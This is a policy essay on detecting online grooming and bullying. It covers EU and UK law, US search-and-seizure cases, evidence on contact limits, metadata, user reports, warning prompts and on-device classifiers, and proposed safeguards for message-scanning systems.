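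Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl (*EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026) that any text allowing mass surveillance would fail in court. The Irish government, which chairs the Council's side of the talks, considered bypassing the negotiators by approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups, but denies having contacted them.

The negotiators had provisionally agreed by June to exclude encrypted messages, but a document leaked on 1 December cast doubt on that. In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), the German Bar Association warns that Ireland has proposed to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Companies might then be able to scan messages on users' own devices.

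Reuter adds that the negotiators are discussing combining voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, because Parliament would be accepting what it opposes and further measures as well. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against scanning people without suspicion (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

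National ambassadors discussed the Council's position on 2 December, and the negotiators plan to finish on 8 December. Reuter considers it far from certain that they will. If they fail, the interim exemption still applies until April 2028.

### Is it proportionate to scan everyone?

The legal case against scanning private messages rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private communications and personal data. A law may limit these rights only if it leaves their essence intact and is necessary and proportionate to its aim. In Schrems (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that giving public authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. If that reasoning applied to scanning, scanning would be unlawful however much it helped children.

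Supporters can reply that a company scans the messages and the authorities receive only what its reviewers confirm. But Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance without suspicion doesn't become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily.

The lawmakers behind the July regulation accepted part of the objection, acknowledging in the preamble that voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users and that permanent monitoring of everyone's communications interferes with confidentiality. Such interference can be lawful if it is proportionate, but the wording is awkward for the Council and the Commission, which now want to make the temporary exemption permanent.

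In their 2022 opinion on the proposed law, the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, objected to grooming detection in particular. They concluded that it went beyond what was necessary and proportionate, and recommended removing it from the proposal. They considered automated analysis of people's conversations especially intrusive and prone to error. They seem to have based their error rate on a misreading of Microsoft's 88% figure, but their objection to analysing the text of private conversations doesn't depend on that rate.

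The main reply is that children have fundamental rights too. Under the Charter, a child's best interests must be a primary consideration, and abuse violates a child's dignity, physical integrity and privacy. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, weighed a child's protection against confidentiality in *K.U. v. Finland* (2008). Someone had posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law prevented the police from finding out who had posted it. The court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy, because confidentiality can't always outweigh the need to investigate such a crime.

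The ruling makes it hard to argue that private communications must always stay confidential. But it concerned one suspect and an offence the police already knew about, so it supports Parliament's targeted searches more directly than scanning everyone's messages. Targeted searches are less suited to grooming, because a child who has promised to keep a secret won't give the police a suspect. A coalition of child rights groups has called for a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection of every form of abuse, including grooming.

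Children need confidentiality too. The preamble to the July regulation describes it as a prerequisite for secure communication between victims and trusted adults or support organisations. A classifier that looks for secrets, sexual topics and an age difference could flag a conversation in which a girl tells a trusted aunt about abuse.

In its 2025 report, the Commission concluded that the available data "are insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the exemption was proportionate. It rejected judging proportionality by the number of children rescued, given how badly abuse damages a child's life. Nonetheless, it saw no indications that the exemption was disproportionate.

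That last finding only weakly supports scanning, because the Commission had incomplete data and could easily have missed signs of a problem, and its evidence that scanning helps children is mostly about images. The gaps in the data also prevent critics from proving that the exemption is disproportionate.

Better evidence would help both sides, but the proposed rules do little to require it. In Internet Policy Review, Vera Wilde points out that the 2022 proposal applied the same reliability standard to known images, new images and grooming, requiring only that the technology limit errors as far as possible. Wilde suggests that authorities order searches for new material only after someone has registered a plan for testing them. The plan would specify who will decide what counts as a correct result, how, when, and against what baseline. For grooming, it might include how many unflagged conversations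 people will read, which would at last give an estimate of recall.

### The United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act 2023 gives the regulator Ofcom two main ways to influence detection. Ofcom writes codes of practice, which companies can follow to meet their legal duties, and it can issue notices that require a particular company to use a specific technology.

Ofcom's codes can recommend detection software for public content, but the Act doesn't allow them to recommend software that analyses private messages, where much grooming happens. The first codes on illegal content, published in December 2024, recommended hash matching for abuse images in public content. Against grooming, they relied mainly on safer default settings for children's accounts, such as blocking direct messages from strangers, and didn't require a classifier to read children's messages.

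The Act also requires services to protect children from harmful content, including bullying. The limit on private messages applies to bullying too, so a code could recommend detection software for the comments under Mia's drawing but not for a private group where classmates mock her.

Ofcom can issue a technology notice requiring a company to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse content, including grooming, in public or private communications. A notice can also require the company to use its best endeavours to develop such technology. Ofcom must first obtain a report from an independent expert and decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate. Accredited technology must meet government-approved minimum standards of accuracy.

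The UK's Online Safety Act contains no exemption for encrypted services. When Parliament was completing the law in September 2023, a minister said Ofcom would require scanning only where it was technically feasible. The statement reassured some companies, but the Act does not include that limit.

Ofcom began consulting on the accuracy standards in December 2024. Grooming is a difficult case for any such standard because a laboratory test could measure recall and the false-positive rate on a fixed set of chats, but precision would also depend on how common grooming was on each service.

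### The United States

The federal reporting law explicitly doesn't require companies to monitor users or search for abuse, so a company that never scans has less to report than one that scans.

Requiring companies to scan messages could weaken prosecutions. The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution, which limits government searches, doesn't normally apply to companies. But if the government orders or strongly encourages a private search, a court may treat the company as a government agent. The Supreme Court did this in 1989 in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association*, a case about drug tests that railway companies carried out under federal rules. If Congress required every messaging service to scan for grooming, defendants could argue that each scan was a warrantless government search and ask the court to exclude the evidence.

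Defendants argue that a company's voluntary scanning is a government search, but they usually lose. Courts have generally accepted that companies have their own business reasons for keeping abuse material off their services. The duty to report what a scan finds doesn't by itself make the scan a government search.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a government body or agent. AOL had forwarded an email to NCMEC without opening it, after one of the four attached images matched AOL's list of known abuse images. An NCMEC analyst then opened the email and all four attachments. The court held that opening the email was a search because the analyst had examined more than AOL had.

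Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has matched but no employee has viewed. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), one court let a detective view the files without a warrant because a hash match made their contents virtually certain. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another court ruled that an officer needed a warrant to open four images that Google had matched but no employee had viewed in that user's account.

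The reasoning in *Miller* applies poorly to grooming flags. A classifier's score is an estimate, and nobody has examined the same conversation before, so the police can't be virtually certain of its contents. This is another reason for a company to have an employee read a conversation before reporting it.

Public schools are part of the government, so there is no question of whether they are government agents. The Supreme Court ruled in *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985) that school staff can search a pupil without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds. Monitoring software reads every pupil's documents without any prior suspicion, but the court has also allowed some searches without suspicion, such as drug tests for school athletes. Schools can argue that they own the accounts and have told pupils about the monitoring. The jury in the Lawrence case will consider a version of this dispute.

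## Can children be protected with less reading of private messages?

Platforms can also protect children by limiting who may write to them, monitoring account activity, acting on users' reports or warning people in time. Some of these measures require software or staff to read more than others do, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

| Measure | What the platform reads | Whom it affects | Best evidence |
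|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on contact | Ages and lists of friends | Adults who want to write to a child they don't know | Mostly reasoning |
| Behavioural signals | Who writes to whom, how often and from which account | Everyone | A survey of 13 providers |
| User reports | Only what a user sends in | The person reported | The same survey |
| Scanning suspects or open chat | Suspects' messages, or public ones | People under suspicion, or users of public chat | Arithmetic and one audit |
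| Warning before someone posts | The draft, by software | People about to post something offensive | A large randomised trial |
| Warning on a child's phone | Nothing, since only the phone reads the messages | The child | Surveys |

### Limits on contact

Platforms can keep strangers from starting to win a child's trust by blocking their first message. According to Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), the company restricted adults in 2021 from starting private chats on Instagram and Messenger with teenagers they aren't connected to. It also made accounts private by default for new users under 16 in the United States. Neither step requires software to read conversations or flag anyone as a suspect.

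The limits don't stop an adult the child has already accepted as a friend, or one the child knows offline. They also work only if the platform knows its users' ages. The football coach Meta traced through Lantern was posing on Instagram as a teenage girl, so a rule about adults would have stopped him only if Instagram had known he was an adult.

In a 2026 settlement with the attorneys general of 52 American states and territories, Meta agreed to assess the age of every Instagram and Facebook user there within a year. According to the digital rights group EFF (2026), which opposes the settlement, if Meta uses a commercially available method, the settlement allows it to mistake at most 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 or 17 for adults. Those users could lose the protections for teenagers. The limits don't count anyone who deliberately gets round the check.

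The settlement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may mistake for teenagers, though those adults can appeal. EFF objects because they would face restrictions meant for children. The same mistake matters for grooming, since an adult classed as a teenager could get past the barrier between adults and children. New users who decline the age check for 14 days are also treated as teenagers. A platform could close this gap by treating an unchecked account as a child's when it receives messages and as an adult's when it writes to a child.

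Contact limits replace some reading of messages with other data collection. Under the settlement, Meta must monitor adult accounts for signs that the user evaded the age check. Parents who supervise a teenager's account will also see the username of everyone who messages the teenager. This doesn't show them the messages, but a username alone could reveal that their child belongs to a support group for gay teenagers.

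### Behaviour instead of words

Suppose two adults each write to 30 children in a week. One coaches a swimming club, and the children are members who mostly reply. The other opened his account on Monday, shares no friends with the children, and has been blocked by 12 of them. Software could tell the two adults apart without reading their messages.

Many companies already use metadata, meaning information about a message or account, to fight abuse. *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) reports a 2021 survey of 13 people at online services that together had billions of users. Nine said their service used metadata this way. All nine looked at internet addresses, usernames and how often an account did things, and five looked at who was connected to whom. Six used metadata to detect sexual exploitation of children, a category that includes grooming.

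When survey respondents named the most useful method for each of 12 kinds of abuse, metadata was not the clear first choice for any of them. Several respondents said they used it to choose cases for a moderator to examine, which seems the right role for it. The swimming coach may still look suspicious in his first week, and an offender who approaches a single child leaves almost no pattern in the metadata.

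Metadata can also be as private as the text of a message. It can show that a girl writes to a rape crisis line every night, and the EU's confidentiality rules protect metadata for that reason.

### Reports by users

All 13 respondents relied on user reports, more than on any other method. Reporting works even on encrypted services, because recipients already have the messages and can pass them on, and the company sees only what someone chooses to send.

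The respondents strongly preferred automated scanning for detecting abuse images, but for grooming and similar offences they favoured scanning and user reports equally. Pfefferkorn's summary of the survey, *Why Encryption and Online Safety Go Hand-in-Hand* (Stanford FSI), infers that encryption affects the detection of grooming less than the detection of abuse images.

The tie is weaker evidence than it looks because four of the 13 services didn't scan, so their respondents had little reason to choose scanning. Among the nine that did, scanning ranked first for grooming, but user reports still ranked first for harassment and hate speech. The survey therefore gives more support for relying on user reports against bullying than against grooming. It was also small, drew mainly on Pfefferkorn's own contacts and didn't define "most useful".

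Some children won't report anyone because they have promised to keep a secret, and others may want to report but not find a way to do it. Only eight of the 12 services with an in-app reporting tool said it covered child sexual exploitation. Adding that option would cost little and would not require reading anyone's messages.

### Scanning fewer people

A platform can also use reports to decide whom to scan. Suppose that half of the accounts children report for grooming really belong to groomers. Out of 1,000 reported accounts, a detector with 80% recall would flag 400 of the 500 groomers. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the 500 innocent users, or 25 people, its precision would be 94%. The detector that scanned a million conversations had a precision of 0.8%, despite a lower false-positive rate of 1%.

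With only 1,000 accounts to check, moderators might read all the messages in them and catch the other 100 groomers too. Software would help mostly by showing them where to start. Either way, the method misses offenders nobody has reported, although behavioural signals could add some of them to the list.

Platforms can also limit scanning to open chat, where people don't expect privacy. Kaushik and Hasan's audit of Roblox suggests that grooming occurs there. Invitations to move to a private conversation may also appear in open chat, where a platform can act on them.

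### Warnings before people post

For public abuse, a platform can ask people to think again before they post, as Instagram and several other services do. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a Twitter trial of 219,052 people who tried to post an offensive reply in English during six weeks in 2021. Half of them saw a prompt that let them edit, delete or post the reply, and the other half posted as usual.

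People posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. About a third of the edits made the reply less offensive, while most of the rest changed nothing important or disguised a swear word. Over the whole trial, the group that saw prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies.

The reduction was small partly because Twitter showed each person at most two prompts a day. People in the comparison group sent an average of 6.2 offensive replies each, but only about 2.1 of these would have qualified for a prompt. The effect also faded, with people cancelling 11% of replies at their first prompt and fewer at later ones.

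The total number of replies didn't fall, so there is no sign that the prompts discouraged ordinary conversation. People who saw prompts also received slightly fewer offensive replies (2.9% of replies, against 3.1% for others). All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

Hiding offensive posts from other users had less effect on behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 people in each. In the first, software hid a comment only after somebody had reported it, which cut views of offensive comments by 12%. In the second, software scored each post as it appeared and hid those scoring 0.70 or more, which cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither filter led people to visit more, post more or write offensive content less often.

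This counts against the hope that hiding mockery would keep someone like Mia posting her drawings. But the trials measured ordinary members, who see few offensive comments. In the first trial's comparison group, the average person saw about 2.4 among 360 comments in a month. People who are being bullied see far more, and the trials didn't look at them separately. Hiding the posts at least meant that fewer people read them.

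Hiding posts didn't change how people wrote, possibly because they weren't told their posts had been hidden. Grüning and Katsaros cite a study of Facebook in which similar comments became less likely after a comment was removed and its author was notified, while hiding a comment without notice had no significant effect.

A longer conversation doesn't seem to work better than a short prompt. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users to talk to a chatbot after moderators had removed their toxic comments. Of the people they contacted, 12% responded, and 893 took part. About a fifth of the participants reflected on their behaviour, but their toxic comments didn't fall significantly over the next month compared with a control group.

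All these trials concern rude comments, many of which people write in anger. A groomer has planned what he is doing, so a prompt is unlikely to change his mind. A warning shown to the child would do more good.

### What parents and teenagers would say to a stranger

A warning is most useful if it suggests something a child would actually do. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Vulnerable to Resilient*, showed 51 American parents and 23 teenagers ten simulated chats in which a friendly stranger's requests became more intrusive. For each chat, the participants wrote the reply they thought would keep a teenager safe. Many of the 740 replies did more than one thing:

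- 70% set a boundary, for example by keeping the conversation to suitable topics.
- 56% refused directly, ended the conversation or threatened to report the stranger.
- 35% showed that the teenager understood the risk, most often by mentioning that a parent or someone else knew about the chat.
- 16% avoided the question, for example by changing the subject.

Parents and teenagers gave similar answers, mostly setting boundaries early and refusing directly once the stranger asked for something sexual or proposed a meeting. A warning that offers only a button to block the sender would therefore suit the late stages better than the early ones, when many teenagers still want to be polite. Zhang and colleagues suggest that apps could recognise the stage a conversation has reached and propose a suitable reply.

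The survey covered what people would say, not what they want platforms to do, and it didn't test whether any of the replies would deter a groomer. The participants also knew the study was about unwanted sexual approaches, whereas a child in a real conversation might take weeks to recognise one. More than half of the teenagers said they had already experienced such an approach, while parents were more likely to answer that their child hadn't or that they didn't know.

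### Detection on the child's own phone

An app could give such warnings without sending any messages to the company. It would work like this:

1. The app includes a small classifier, which the company updates along with the rest of the app.
2. An encrypted message arrives, and the phone decrypts it so that the child can read it.
3. The classifier scores the message together with the ones before it. The text and the score stay on the phone.
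4. If the score passes the threshold, the app warns the child and offers some choices, such as blocking the sender, contacting a helpline or reporting the conversation.
5. If the child chooses to report, the app sends the conversation to the company. Otherwise, nobody else learns of the warning.

The software processes every message, but no other person sees it, so a false alarm does much less damage than one reported to the police. Too many false alarms would still make the warnings less useful. In the example of a million conversations, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate raised about 125 false alarms for every true one. Children who saw that many needless warnings would soon ignore them, as Twitter's users began to do.

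Phones also need small models, and the smaller version of Qwen3Guard was clearly worse than the larger one at recognising hate speech.

The dispute begins at the fifth step. If the app alerts the company, a parent or the police whenever the score passes the threshold, without the child's agreement, detection on the device becomes client-side scanning ("client" is the technical term for the user's device). The same software on an adult's phone could check messages before the app encrypts them.

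In August 2021, Apple announced a feature that would warn children about nude pictures in its messaging app and tell the parents of a child under 13 who looked at or sent one anyway. After criticism, Apple dropped the alerts to parents and kept the warnings. It also planned to have iPhones compare photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage, and to have staff review an account after about 30 matches. It abandoned that plan in December 2022.

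Fourteen security researchers, including Ross Anderson, argued against client-side scanning in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). Encryption is supposed to guarantee that only the people in a conversation can read it. If software on the phone can pass the text to someone else, that guarantee is gone, even though the message is still encrypted in transit. The researchers also warned that attackers could exploit the software and that governments could demand that it scan for other material.

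A client-side scanner can report a device's owner to someone else, while a virus scanner protects the owner. ECLAG overlooks this difference when it replies that phones already run virus checks.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the intelligence agency GCHQ, gave a more careful reply in 2022. They argued that each design should be judged on its own risks, and said they had found no reason why client-side scanning couldn't be safe in many situations. For grooming, they suggested a model on the phone that would warn the child and encourage them to report the conversation. This is the five-step version above, so the two sides disagree less about grooming than about scanning in general.

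Supporters of automatic reports are right that the five-step version may fail the child who needs help most, one who trusts the groomer and dismisses every warning. But an automatic alert can also expose a child who is confiding in a trusted adult, or reveal a teenager's sexuality to a hostile family, as a school alert did in Durham. It makes sense to start with warnings that stay on the phone and test whether children act on them. The EU's renewed exemption wouldn't cover automatic reports from encrypted chats in any case.

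### Safeguards for systems that do scan

Some companies will go on scanning private messages. Each of these safeguards would address a failure that has already occurred or that the way companies report now would hide:

| Safeguard | Failure it would address |
|---|---|
| A stated threshold | A company flags fewer people and presents the drop in false alarms as better detection |
| Published precision and an estimate of missed cases | A detector looks accurate because it flags only the most blatant offenders |
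| Tests by language | A good average hides a language in which the detector misses most of the harm |
| Human review before any report | Police receive conversations that nobody has read |
| Notice to the user | Someone loses an account without learning which message or picture was the reason |
| Appeal to a person who had no part in the first decision | The same software or reviewer repeats the mistake |
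| Outside audit | A company judges its own work, or somebody quietly adds new targets |

Outsiders would learn little from the threshold alone, because a score of 0.70 from one classifier means something different from 0.70 from another. The company should also publish the precision and estimated recall at that threshold, separately for each tool. The European Commission found that the five companies that report to the EU instead gave a single error figure for all their tools together. They didn't use the standard form that the Commission issued in November 2024, saying it came too late in the reporting period.

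Estimating missed cases is the hardest requirement because it involves reading conversations that the system did not flag. A company could read fewer of them by sampling those that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases should be most common. This would give a minimum, not a full count, but it would show whether the threshold was too high. Google told the European Commission that it monitors both the precision and the recall of its tools, so it may already have estimates it could publish.

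Telling people that they have been reported can interfere with an investigation, so the company could delay notice for a fixed period, which police could extend only by giving a reason. Without a final date, people whom the police have cleared might never learn that they were reported. If an appeal succeeds, the company should also correct its report to NCMEC and remove any signal it has shared through Lantern.

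An auditor must be able to choose which cases to examine, because a company that picks the sample can leave out its worst mistakes. The auditor also needs the power to stop a system, whereas Europol's fundamental rights officer merely advises.
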